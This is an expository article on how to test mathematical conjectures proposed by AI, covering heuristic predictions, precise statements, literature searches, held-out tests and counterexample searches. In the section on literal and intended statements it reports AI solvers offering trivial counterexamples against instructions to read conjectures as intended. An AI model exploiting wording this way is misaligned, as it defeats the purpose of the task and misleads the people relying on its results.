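# Checking mathematical conjectures proposed by AI: numerical tests, partial verification and expert review

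## What an AI-proposed conjecture is and why it rarely gets a simple verdict

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone proposes as true without a proof. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to the statement, and a proven statement is a theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, was a conjecture from 1859 until November 2026 and is now a theorem. For most of that time only people proposed conjectures, usually after years of work in the area. AI models now propose them too, such as formulas for a constant, bounds on the speed of an algorithm, and predictions about large random systems. Some come with a proof, but many come with an argument that falls short of a proof or a list of cases in which the formula worked, and an evaluator has to decide how far to believe them.

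The strongest tool for that job is a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. Many of the AI results of 2026 rely on one called Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) explains that a small trusted core of Lean does the checking. If the proof passes, the formal statement is a theorem, whether or not anyone understands why. But a proof assistant can't settle a conjecture on its own, because it needs a proof to check and a conjecture by definition doesn't have one.

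### The twin prime prediction

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. In that bare form it gives a tester nothing to measure, since a computer could list pairs for ever without reaching a count that confirmed or contradicted it. In 1923 the British mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood put forward a sharper version, which predicts how many pairs there are up to any large number x:

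$$2C_2\int_2^x \frac{dt}{(\log t)^2}, \qquad C_2 \approx 0.6601618$$

Here log is the natural logarithm and C₂ is the twin prime constant. Maynard (2019) explains where the formula comes from in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*. By the prime number theorem, a whole number near t has a chance of about 1/log t of being prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a chance of about 1/(log t)², and adding up those chances gives the integral. But they are not independent, because if n is odd, so is n + 2. The estimate therefore needs a correction for each prime p, which is the chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2, divided by the same chance for two unrelated numbers. For p = 2 the correction is 1/2 divided by 1/4, which is 2. For p = 3 it is 3/4, for p = 5 it is 15/16, and for larger primes it approaches 1. Multiplied together, the corrections give 2C₂, about 1.3203.

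This is a heuristic derivation, an argument that yields a definite prediction but rests on at least one unproved assumption. Here the assumption is that the corrections account for all the dependence between n being prime and n + 2 being prime. Maynard also describes a second method, the circle method, which rewrites the count as an integral and evaluates the parts that mathematicians know how to handle. Those parts give exactly the same formula. The remaining parts should be negligible, but nobody knows how to prove it.

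The prediction is testable because it has a numerical anchor, a number that the conjecture predicts and that someone can compute independently. The formula predicts 440,367.7 pairs below 10⁸. The actual number is 440,312, so the prediction is too high by about 56, or one part in 8,000. Without the constant, the integral would give about 333,500, which is about a quarter too low, so the count tests the constant as well as the general shape of the formula. Maynard's figures go up to 10¹⁵, where the error is about 750,000 in a count of 1.18 trillion.

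For very large x, the integral is close to x/(log x)², so the prediction can also be written in that simpler form. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, tabulates both versions. They agree in the limit, but at 10⁸ the simpler formula gives 389,107, which is about 12% too low. Even here, an evaluator who knew only the simpler formula might have rejected a very good conjecture.

The count of 440,312 is exact, but often there is only enough computing time to check a sample. The comparison must then account for the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate made from a sample. Suppose someone picked a million whole numbers below 10⁸ at random and checked whether each one begins a twin pair. About 4,400 would, give or take 66, which scales up to an estimate of roughly 440,000 pairs with a standard error near 6,600. That is precise enough to reject 333,500 but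 not to distinguish 440,312 from 440,368.

### Evidence and settlement

The twin prime conjecture is still open in both its basic and sharper forms. Settling it would require a proof or a refutation, and the agreement above is neither. That agreement still seems to be substantial evidence, though Hardy and Littlewood themselves give a reason for caution.

They made a second conjecture about primes, which says roughly that no block of k consecutive whole numbers higher up contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to k. They based it on the primes below 200, and by 1974 others had verified it for k up to 500. But Caldwell recounts that Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards had proved in 1972 that it contradicts the general form of the twin prime prediction, which covers any pattern of primes that divisibility does not rule out. One such pattern fits 4,954 primes into a stretch of about 48,000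 numbers, which is more primes than the first 48,000 numbers contain. At least one of the two conjectures is therefore false. Most mathematicians think it is the second, and Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever compute a case where it fails.

So a statement can pass every test anyone can run and still probably be false. But the kind of evidence matters more here than the number of cases checked. One of the two conjectures was always better supported, because it has a derivation behind it and a constant that matches to four digits, while the other had a pattern in small numbers.

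A conjecture that covers every case of some kind is easier to refute than one about a limit, because a single counterexample is enough. A count of twin primes up to some number, for example, could be far from the value given by a conjectured formula without strictly refuting it, because the formula only describes what happens in the limit.

### Four questions

An evaluator also has to determine whether the statement is true, whether it says what its author meant, whether it is new, and whether it is worth having. Results that Liu collects from 2026 show that a statement can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others.

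In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the problems left by Paul Erdős, and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized them in Lean. The proof of problem 397 was correct, but the result was not new, because the problem had appeared on the 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. A literature search can catch a case like that, at least in principle, but it cannot catch everything. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, all with Lean certificates, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

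Even a formally verified proof may not establish the intended statement. In September OpenAI released a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Lean cannot resolve that dispute, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement matches the intended one.

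In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose local volume-scaling factor is a nonzero constant is invertible. Alpöge's counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions that meets this condition but is not invertible, and it refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three up. Others verified it in a proof assistant within a day. The result is true, new and what Alpöge meant to state, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

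Nobody used to need to ask separately whether a mathematical result was worth having. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that a difficult proof more or less brought significance with it, and that easily produced proofs have broken this link. On this view, people assign importance, and a community may fairly revise it when proofs become abundant. That seems right, and it means that two competent evaluators can agree on every technical fact about a conjecture and still disagree about its worth without either being mistaken. A useful verdict on worth therefore has to specify the purpose, such as supplying a lemma that somebody needs, testing a method, or explaining something puzzling.

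### What has changed by late 2026

An evaluator can no longer assume that an interesting conjecture will stay open for years and that the main thing to do with it is gather evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and counts dozens solved in a few months. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is a library of roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

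The first question about a new conjecture is whether someone can prove or disprove it with reasonable effort. In Liu's case studies, one system of AI agents proved a result on algebraic groups in 44 minutes, after a strong model working alone had given a wrong proof. The same system, on a newer model, took five hours to find a counterexample in combinatorics. A larger team of agents needed about five days for another combinatorial problem. These are short times to spend on a conjecture that matters to anybody.

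An attempt can also fail, or produce something that itself needs checking. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days the company had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. An AI proof in ordinary prose is therefore a strong reason to look further, while a proof that Lean accepts settles the formal statement. This difference matters more as the volume of AI-assisted work grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

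Some conjectures remain out of reach even after AI has been used to work on them, and the twin prime conjecture is a good example. Since 2014 the best theorem had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. On 31 August 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered the bound to 240. Four days later it stood at 186, after three further improvements by AI companies and their researchers. Su Weijie of OpenAI made the last of these with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. In a Chinese-language interview, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su said the twin prime conjecture itself was still far off. Even a powerful unproved assumption about primes lowers the bound only to 6. Finer optimisation will not lower it from there to the 2 that the conjecture requires, because of the parity barrier: the sieve methods behind all these results struggle to tell numbers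 with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number. For a conjecture in this position, the only support available is numerical evidence and heuristic derivations. The same is true of a minor conjecture that a week of computing could settle but that nobody considers worth the money.

Other conjectures are still too vague to prove. For example, the claim that there are "roughly" x/(log x)² twin primes up to x has at least two readings. If it means that the count stays within a fixed factor of the formula, it is very likely true. If it means that the ratio of the count to the formula tends to 1, it is false unless Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture is wrong, because they predict a ratio of about 1.32. A prover would have to pick a reading, possibly one the author did not intend. Trial calculations help by showing which readings are plausible.

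Conjectures from theoretical physics pose a different difficulty, because there may be no proof for a proof assistant to check and sometimes no agreed definition of the object in question. A physicist's derivation may drop terms that look small or treat an infinite system as a large finite one, and physicists often have good reason to trust the result. Publication doesn't settle much either. Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes an article in the journal *Physics Letters B* built on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to read it and concluded that it was nonsense. He worries about papers that get through peer review because they look technically correct. An independent number to compare with the prediction is therefore very useful, because the sophistication of the formalism doesn't affect whether the two agree.

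### The order of the checks

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the checks on AI research by the strength of the signal. Formal verifiers come first, then executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. Ranking the checks by effort gives a different order, which is a better guide to what an evaluator should do first, since an easy check that refutes a conjecture makes the others unnecessary. The usual sequence, from least to most effort, is as follows, though neighbouring steps may switch places for a particular problem.

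1. Write down the exact statement and search the literature for it. From this point on, a model can attempt a proof or disproof in the background, within a fixed budget.
2. Compute small and extreme cases, looking for a counterexample.
3. Derive a number that the conjecture predicts, compute it by an independent method, and ask whether the agreement could be luck.
4. Simulate, if exact computation is out of reach. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so precision soon becomes expensive.
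5. Go through the supporting argument step by step and mark every assumption that lacks a proof.
6. Have AI reviewers search the argument for errors, and put into a proof assistant whatever parts of it can go there.
7. Ask experts in the field, whose time is the scarcest resource of all, and save for them what the earlier steps could not answer: usually whether the statement is the right one, whether it is really new, and whether anyone should care.

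## Fixing the exact statement before testing it

Changing the order of a few words can make a deep conjecture trivial. In 1936 Harald Cramér conjectured that there is a constant C such that, for every prime p, the gap to the next prime is at most C(log p)². If the order is changed to "for every prime p there is a constant C such that the gap is at most C(log p)²", the statement is trivially true, because C can be different for each prime. A model that writes "prime gaps are at most about (log p)²" has stated neither version, and no computation can count for or against the claim until someone chooses an exact statement.

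### What to write down first

An evaluator should therefore make a short record before running anything:

- the objects that the conjecture is about, and the range they come from
- the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") in order, with a note of what each constant may depend on
- every hypothesis, including those that people in the field leave unsaid, such as that a graph is finite or that multiplication is commutative
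- the trivial cases, such as 0, 1, the empty set or the group with one element, and whether the conjecture covers them
- the result that would count as a refutation
- the predicted values, with a date, before anyone computes the real ones

Deciding what would count as a refutation is hardest when the conjecture is about a limit, as with Hardy and Littlewood's twin prime formula. An evaluator can still state beforehand that an error above 1% at 10⁸ would count heavily against it. Setting the threshold afterwards is unreliable, since almost any error can look tolerable to someone who already knows its size. The evaluator also has to record which version of the formula is being tested, because Hardy and Littlewood's integral would pass this test and the simplified formula would fail.

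The model that proposes a conjecture can help make its statement precise. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had agents start from a published paper and write one new conjecture in a fixed form: a list of objects and assumptions, then a single assertion with all quantifiers and hypotheses explicit, in at most 300 words. An expert who had not read the original paper had to be able to understand it. A second model then refereed the result for clarity, correctness and novelty, and other models checked the referee's serious objections. Each agent had a budget of $7 and an hour, so asking for a precise statement is not expensive.

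### Searching for the same claim

The literature search comes next because it takes little work and can settle the conjecture. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI effort in which 13 of Erdős's problems were counted as addressed. For eight of them, the solution was already in the literature.

Searching by keyword can miss an earlier solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney recalls working on Erdős problem 490 as a graduate student and eventually finding that it had been solved in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't describe the problem. A search should therefore look for the claim in other terminology, and for special cases, stronger theorems and refutations as well as exact matches. It may also reveal an error in the statement itself, as when the work with GPT-5 turned up a misprint in Erdős problem 1041.

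A further reason to search is that an AI model may propose the same conjecture more than once. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) reports 792 generated conjectures, of which only about 420 were distinct. Removing the duplicates first saves nearly half the testing and prevents anyone from counting the same success twice.

### Literal and intended statements

The literal statement of a conjecture is what its wording means, and the intended statement is what its author meant. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* how often the two may differ when strong models try to settle conjectures as written. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures that mathematicians posed in recent arXiv preprints. From a June 2026 snapshot, they removed papers outside mathematics and used language models to filter out statements that seemed already settled, which left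 1,924 conjectures. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

Each conjecture went through up to three passes, with a stronger model each time, and only unresolved conjectures went on to the next pass. The first model had the full paper and web access. The later models had the relevant definitions and the earlier attempts, but no web access.

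| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | 200 | 70 | 55 |

That left 75 conjectures unresolved. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the pass. A new instance of the same model reviewed each of the 125 proposed solutions, and 84% passed. No expert checked the solutions, and the solver and reviewer could make the same mistakes. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

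Some of the counterexamples were very small. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. A statement that every group of some kind contains an element of prime order, for example, is false for the trivial group, but nobody who makes such a statement has that group in mind. Another model offered a graph with a single vertex and called it a "literal counterexample". In a geometric case, according to the reviewing model, the solver had exploited a missing hypothesis of projectivity or properness, which are standard conditions that rule out objects with points missing at infinity. The solvers gave these counterexamples even though their instructions told them to read each conjecture in the spirit that its authors intended.

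The reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", or ones a specialist would try first, and marked many of them as cases the authors had plausibly meant to exclude. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples needed a choice that was not obvious. The easy refutations therefore often concern the wording, while the harder ones seem to concern the mathematics itself. A specialist might sort the cases differently from the model.

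Some of the proofs also lacked novelty. Nine concerned conjectures already settled in a later version of the paper or in another preprint, although three of the nine included an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from known results.

A loose statement can also be provable by accident. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, leaves out Vaught's conjecture for this reason. The conjecture concerns how many countable structures satisfy a given set of axioms. In the version the collection had inherited, the conjecture is roughly that this number never lies strictly between the size of the set of whole numbers and the size of the set of real numbers. This follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which is that no size lies between those two, so someone could prove it by assuming the hypothesis, without addressing the difficulty that interests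 logicians.

### What carries over to AI-written conjectures

The OpenConjecture statements came from people, who can usually explain what they meant. Even a vague old problem has a history that others can consult. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Barreto, a contributor to the Erdős problems website, used AI to solve one interpretation of a vaguely worded problem. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version they regarded as the real one, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it.

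An AI-written conjecture may have no such history. One can ask the model what it meant, but the answer may just be a new statement that avoids the counterexample. The evaluator has to decide what the intended statement is, and should do so before testing. If a model can find a missing hypothesis in a careful mathematician's conjecture for a dollar or two, it's worth spending that on the same attack against an AI-written one. But the percentages don't carry over, because the conjectures come from a different source.

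Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, offer some direct evidence on defects in AI-written statements. Their system writes conjectures and has other agents criticize the wording and try to settle each one. They gave 100 finished conjectures to an automated prover, which had five hours for each and saw only the statement. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Of those 54, six lacked a necessary assumption, two were ambiguous and two gave the prover too little information. Long and colleagues conclude that only 10% of the conjectures had a defect of this kind. But they looked for defects only among the unresolved conjectures, so the figure would be higher if any of the 11 refutations relied on a missing assumption.

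The refutation rate of 11% can't be fairly compared with OpenConjecture's 35%, because the system had already discarded candidates that its own agents could settle, and the prover was different. Kambhamettu and colleagues made a smaller comparison. When their agents received a full map of how earlier theorems build on one another, the referee flagged none of nine conjectures as false. With the map's explanations removed or its links scrambled, the referee flagged four of 18. Even at that second rate, a set of nine conjectures would have none flagged about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the map helps.

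### How common literal gaps are

Even published theorems with proofs often fail as written. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports a study of this in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol identify each arXiv paper's main theorems and look for counterexamples. After a verification step, the study classified each counterexample by severity. The paper counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

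| Outcome | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 234 papers (35.7%) | 83 papers (60.6%) |
| Literal gap, although the intent is clear | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major error, so that a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

In the earlier group, 43% of the papers with a counterexample had only a literal gap. A counterexample is therefore a poor guide to how much is wrong until someone compares it with the intended statement. A search for counterexamples also won't find a broken proof of a true theorem.

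Gehrunger thinks the improvement is probably due to authors now running AI checks before posting. He adds that models may find it harder to spot errors in arguments that AI helped write. Literal gaps fell much less than the other two kinds of error, perhaps because authors don't bother to fix them.

Reading a statement seems to reveal fewer defects than searching for counterexamples to it. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, four doctoral students rated how self-contained the statements were. They gave the top score for assumptions and well-posedness in 93.5% of reviews and reported a specific defect in only 3.6%. Those problems were prepared for a dataset, so they may have had fewer defects than the theorems in Gehrunger's sample. Still, a reader tends to supply a missing hypothesis without noticing, which a search for counterexamples does not do.

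### Freezing the prediction

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in forming the conjecture. Suppose a model tries 1,000 wrong formulas on ten yes-or-no cases, and each formula gets each case right half the time. A given formula has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so about one of the thousand will. If the model presents only that formula, its perfect score seems very unlikely to be luck, even though luck produced it. On ten fresh cases, the formula would again have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

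In *KnottedGraph*, Akgün, Yan and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.6 Sol to guess formulas for the Yamada polynomial, an algebraic expression computed from a graph tangled in space. For the graphs they study, bending the graph does not change the polynomial as long as no strand passes through another. They first compute the exact polynomial for some members of a family of graphs and show the model only those results. When the model proposes a pattern, they turn it into an explicit formula and fix that formula before generating the additional values for the test.

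In one family, each graph corresponds to a word in the letters A and B, which stand for two ways of twisting three strands. The team built its formula from words of at most nine letters. The formula matched the direct calculation on 255 short words, but these include those used to build it. Every coefficient also agreed on 20 held-out words of 101 to 200 letters, which is better evidence. In a simpler family, the formula for mixed sequences of three motifs matched on all 459 words tested.

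A value used to derive a formula can be mistaken for a test of it. Akgün and colleagues work through the word AAABA, whose value was already in the table from which they computed their formula, and they say that it is not an independent test. It can look like one because AAABA is not among the 15 basic words in their construction. Values in published tables may not be independent tests either, since the model may have learned them in training. New cases are safer, preferably larger ones than any computed before.

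### A refutation, a repair and a new test

Suppose a model generates the conjecture that regular graphs can be paired off. A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some of them, and it is regular if every vertex has the same number of edges, called its degree. Pairing off a graph means dividing all its vertices into pairs, each joined by an edge. Old theorems settle this example, so it is easy to see what each repair to the statement does.

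A single vertex and a triangle both refute the claim, because an odd number of vertices can never be paired off. Requiring an even number of vertices fixes this and excludes only graphs for which the claim is false. A graph made of two separate triangles refutes the new version, since it has six vertices but neither triangle can be paired off. Requiring the graph to be connected rules out this counterexample. Both repairs probably just state conditions that a human author would have meant.

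The claim is now that the vertices of every connected regular graph with an even number of vertices can be paired off along edges. All 621 connected graphs of degree 3 with up to 14 vertices satisfy it, but exactly one of the 4,060 with 16 vertices does not. In that graph, a central vertex has one edge to each of three separate clusters of five vertices. The central vertex can pair with a vertex in only one cluster, so each of the other two has five vertices to pair among themselves, which is impossible because five is odd. No unstated convention excludes this graph, so it refutes the intended statement.

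Each edge at the centre of that graph is a bridge, meaning that removing it disconnects the graph. Forbidding bridges rules out this counterexample, but not all counterexamples of degree 4. Two central vertices joined to four clusters of five give a 22-vertex graph of degree 4 that has no bridges and still can't be paired off. So the repaired conjecture has to be that every connected graph of degree 3 without bridges can be paired off.

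The repaired conjecture needs a test on new graphs. The condition on bridges came from the 16-vertex graph, and the 621 smaller graphs had already satisfied a stronger claim, so neither adds support for the repair. The new test could use the bridgeless graphs among the 41,301 connected graphs of degree 3 with 18 vertices. All of them would pass, because Julius Petersen proved the repaired statement in 1891. A repaired conjecture also needs its own literature search, which here would have made the new test unnecessary.

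### When a repair has emptied the claim

Other repairs would also have ruled out the 16-vertex graph. The conjecture could list it as an exception, but replacing one of its five-vertex clusters with a seven-vertex cluster gives an 18-vertex counterexample. The conjecture could be restricted to bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, but Dénes Kőnig proved that case in 1916. Or it could require that deleting any k vertices leaves at most k pieces with an odd number of vertices. W. T. Tutte proved in 1947 that this condition holds exactly when a graph can be paired off, so the conjecture's condition would be equivalent to its conclusion.

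A practical test is to name a case that the repaired claim would settle and that nobody could settle before. If there is none, the repair has left the claim with no new content, however many checks it now passes. Petersen's version would have met this test in 1890, but the version with Tutte's condition never could, because checking the condition already answers the question.

Being strict about the exact statement is easier before the first counterexample turns up. Long and colleagues specify in advance the central object, the assumptions a revision may use and the simplifications that would remove the intended difficulty. Their agents can weaken or split a conjecture within those limits, but can't swap it for an easier problem. After a substantial change, they recheck the supporting arguments.

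Repairing a failed conjecture can produce a stronger claim than retreating to a narrower case. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave two agents a theorem about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. According to the theorem, changing the outcomes of finitely many positions eventually only shifts the pattern of losing positions by whole numbers. Both agents tried to extend this to a family of related games, but in both cases simulations contradicted the whole-number shift. One agent returned to the original game and proposed a refinement for rectangular blocks of changed positions. The other found an older theorem with fractional shifts and proposed a formula for the shift in every game of the family. The formula reproduced the older theorem's results and held for a sample of random alterations. This conjecture is unproved, but it covers the games on which the first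 attempt failed.

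## Testing individual cases and searching for counterexamples

Once a conjecture is stated precisely enough to rule out counterexamples that depend only on loose wording, an evaluator can look for a real one by checking all the small cases in order or by going straight to the cases most likely to fail.

### Checking every small case

A program can test the claim that in every tree (a connected graph without cycles) the independence number is at most the matching number plus 2. The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges among them, and the matching number is the largest number of edges that share no endpoints. The program lists the trees in order of size and computes both numbers for each. All five trees with up to four vertices satisfy the claim. Of the three trees with five vertices, only the star, in which a central vertex joins four outer ones, violates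 it. The outer vertices have no edges among them, so the independence number is 4, but all the edges share the centre, so the matching number is 1. The search can stop there, and because it went in order of size, the star is the smallest counterexample. Anyone can check it by hand.

Such a test needs exact arithmetic, because a rounding error can look like a failure wherever the two sides are equal. It also needs correct inputs, since a single wrong value in a stored table can produce a false counterexample, as Davila (2024) warns in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*. Any failure is therefore worth recomputing with a second program before announcing it.

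The main limit is the number of cases. There are about 12,000 connected graphs with up to eight vertices, but 261,080 with nine, 11.7 million with ten and a billion with eleven. Tests can reach larger graphs in a narrower class. For example, there are only 4,681 connected graphs with up to 16 vertices in which every vertex has degree 3. *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) reports that TxGraffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs, stored all of these degree-3 graphs at the time, along with all connected graphs with up to eight vertices. Checking them would have refuted the previous section's pairing-off claim for connected graphs, which fails at 16 vertices, but not the version for graphs without bridges, whose counterexample has 22.

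### Searching where a failure is likely

A directed search starts from cases that nearly violate the conjecture and changes them to try to produce a counterexample. The star with three outer vertices comes as close as possible to violating the claim about trees, because its independence number is 3 and its matching number is 1. Adding a fourth outer vertex raises the independence number to 4 and keeps the matching number at 1, which gives the counterexample. AutoGraphiX, which Hansen and Caporossi have developed since the late 1990s, automates this kind of search. It adds, deletes and exchanges edges to find graphs with extreme values of a chosen formula.

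It also helps to know where a quantity behaves oddly. Davila (2026), in *Havel–Hakimi Residues of Common-Divisor Graphs*, studies graphs on the whole numbers from 2 to n, with an edge between any two that share a factor greater than 1. Some of the estimates he tried failed when n was near a primorial, a product of the first few primes such as 30, 210 or 2,310. Testing only a sparse sample of values of n could easily have missed these failures.

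AI research agents now routinely search for counterexamples. In *PatternMiner* (2026), an agent searches with mathematical software and uses what it finds to refine the conjecture. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the search to separate agents, and a verifier agent must check a substantive result before it enters the shared record. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) covers the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find how long a simple machine of a given size can run before it halts. A model writes a rule for how the machine's state changes, and the system attempts a proof only if the rule correctly predicts every recorded change, including extra ones generated for this test.

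### Programs that make conjectures

In the mid-1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti, a program that conjectures inequalities between numerical properties of graphs and drops any that fail on a stored graph. Too many weak inequalities pass this test, so Fajtlowicz later added the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new inequality only if it improves on the accepted ones for at least one stored graph. One conjecture that passed was that the residue, a number computed from a graph's degrees alone, never exceeds the independence number. Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé proved it in 1991.

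Other conjectures that survived testing have turned out to be false. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refutes a conjecture made by Graffiti.pc, Ermelinda DeLaViña's successor to the program Graffiti. It gives an infinite family of counterexample graphs, with a proof in Lean. One graph would have been enough to refute the conjecture, but the infinite family also shows that excluding a finite list of exceptions would not make it true.

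TxGraffiti, which Davila began in 2016, fits its inequalities to a table of stored graphs. For a chosen class of graphs, it finds the straight-line bound that holds for all the stored examples with the least total slack. Davila illustrates the method with nine small graphs, three of which are trees. The method produces the false claim about trees above when applied to those three, and it produces the bound that the independence number is at most the matching number when applied to the four regular graphs. TxGraffiti also proposed this second bound in actual use, and it is a theorem for every regular graph with at least one edge. The true bound and the false one both hold for every graph in the table that they cover, because the program chose their coefficients to fit those graphs.

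Davila calls such statements "table-true". His research table holds a few hundred graphs instead of nine, but a conjecture must still hold for every graph in it to be proposed, so the table can't serve as an independent test. He selects the graphs for their extreme properties and adds new counterexamples as they turn up. Some conjectures survive this for years. *In Reverie Together* (2025) describes one from 2016 that was still open, a lower bound on the independence number in terms of numbers computed from the degrees.

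Davila (2026), in *The Zombie Damage Number of a Graph*, used a newer system, Theo-Conjecture, to study a game in which a zombie must always take a shortest path towards a survivor, who tries to damage as many vertices as possible. When a conjecture failed, its counterexample was added to the data before the next round of conjecturing. OpenAI's Codex helped to design the counterexample searches.

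One of the resulting conjectures is that the survivor can damage every vertex of any bridgeless graph with at least ten vertices, all of degree 3. The size condition excludes known exceptions with four, six and eight vertices, so those graphs don't test the conjecture. Davila also proved it for graphs whose shortest cycle has at least five edges, so a search for counterexamples only needs to check graphs that contain a triangle or a cycle of length four.

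| System | What it filters automatically | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Inequalities that fail on a stored graph or add nothing to the accepted ones | Choosing the quantity to bound, and proving or refuting what survives |
| Graffiti.pc | The same, within limits that the user sets on the formulas | Choosing the properties and operations, and supplying new counterexamples |
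| TxGraffiti | Bounds that hold with equality only where accepted bounds already do, apart from some restatements | Curating and correcting the table, judging interest, and proof |
| Theo-Conjecture | Candidates that fail on stored or newly generated graphs | Deciding what matters, wording the final statements, and proof |

### The knot conjecture of 2021

Large collections of examples can also miss a failure when machine learning suggests the conjecture. In 2021, Davies and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained a model to predict the signature of a knot, a whole number that topologists compute from its diagram. The inputs were geometric measurements of the space around the knot. As Davila recounts, they analysed which inputs mattered most to the predictions and combined two of them into a new quantity, the natural slope. Their first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such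 that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K)+c_2$$

Here σ is the signature and vol is the volume of the space around the knot, which is finite for hyperbolic knots. According to their article in *Nature*, several large datasets supported the conjecture. They then refuted it by constructing knots from braids of a special form. In the theorem they eventually proved, the right-hand side is instead a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space gets.

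No single knot could have refuted the first version of the conjecture, because any finite collection of knots satisfies it once the constants are large enough. A counterexample has to be an infinite family in which the left side of the inequality outgrows the volume. More data of the same kind might have suggested that the conjecture was false, if the constants had kept rising, but refuting it required someone to construct such a family.

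### Training a model to refute

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained two small language models to find counterexamples. One proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other writes a Lean proof that it works. They obtained candidate false statements for training by removing hypotheses from theorems. If H₁(x) and H₂(x) together imply C(x), then the claim without H₁ is false if some x satisfies H₂ but not C. Such an x must also violate H₁, since the original theorem would otherwise apply to it. A proof of that violation therefore earns partial credit in training, even when the rest of the proof fails. About 322,000 theorems yielded 575,000 problems, although some may have no counterexample because the dropped hypothesis was unnecessary.

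The trained system solved more problems than any of the models it competed with:

| Test set | Problems | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained system, 1 attempt | Best other model, 9 attempts | Trained system, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Faulty reasoning steps | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Faulty formalizations | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

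But even with nine attempts per problem, the system solved only 29% of the textbook set. Some of the rest may be unsolvable because the model that translated the problems into Lean introduced errors. If the 29% is roughly right for false statements in general, the system's failure to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that a conjecture is true. An evaluator who initially thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false should still give it a 42% chance of being false after the search failed. The much larger models that offered counterexamples to 70 of the 200 OpenConjecture statements are probably better at finding them, but interpreting their failed searches also requires knowing how often they find counterexamples that are known to exist.

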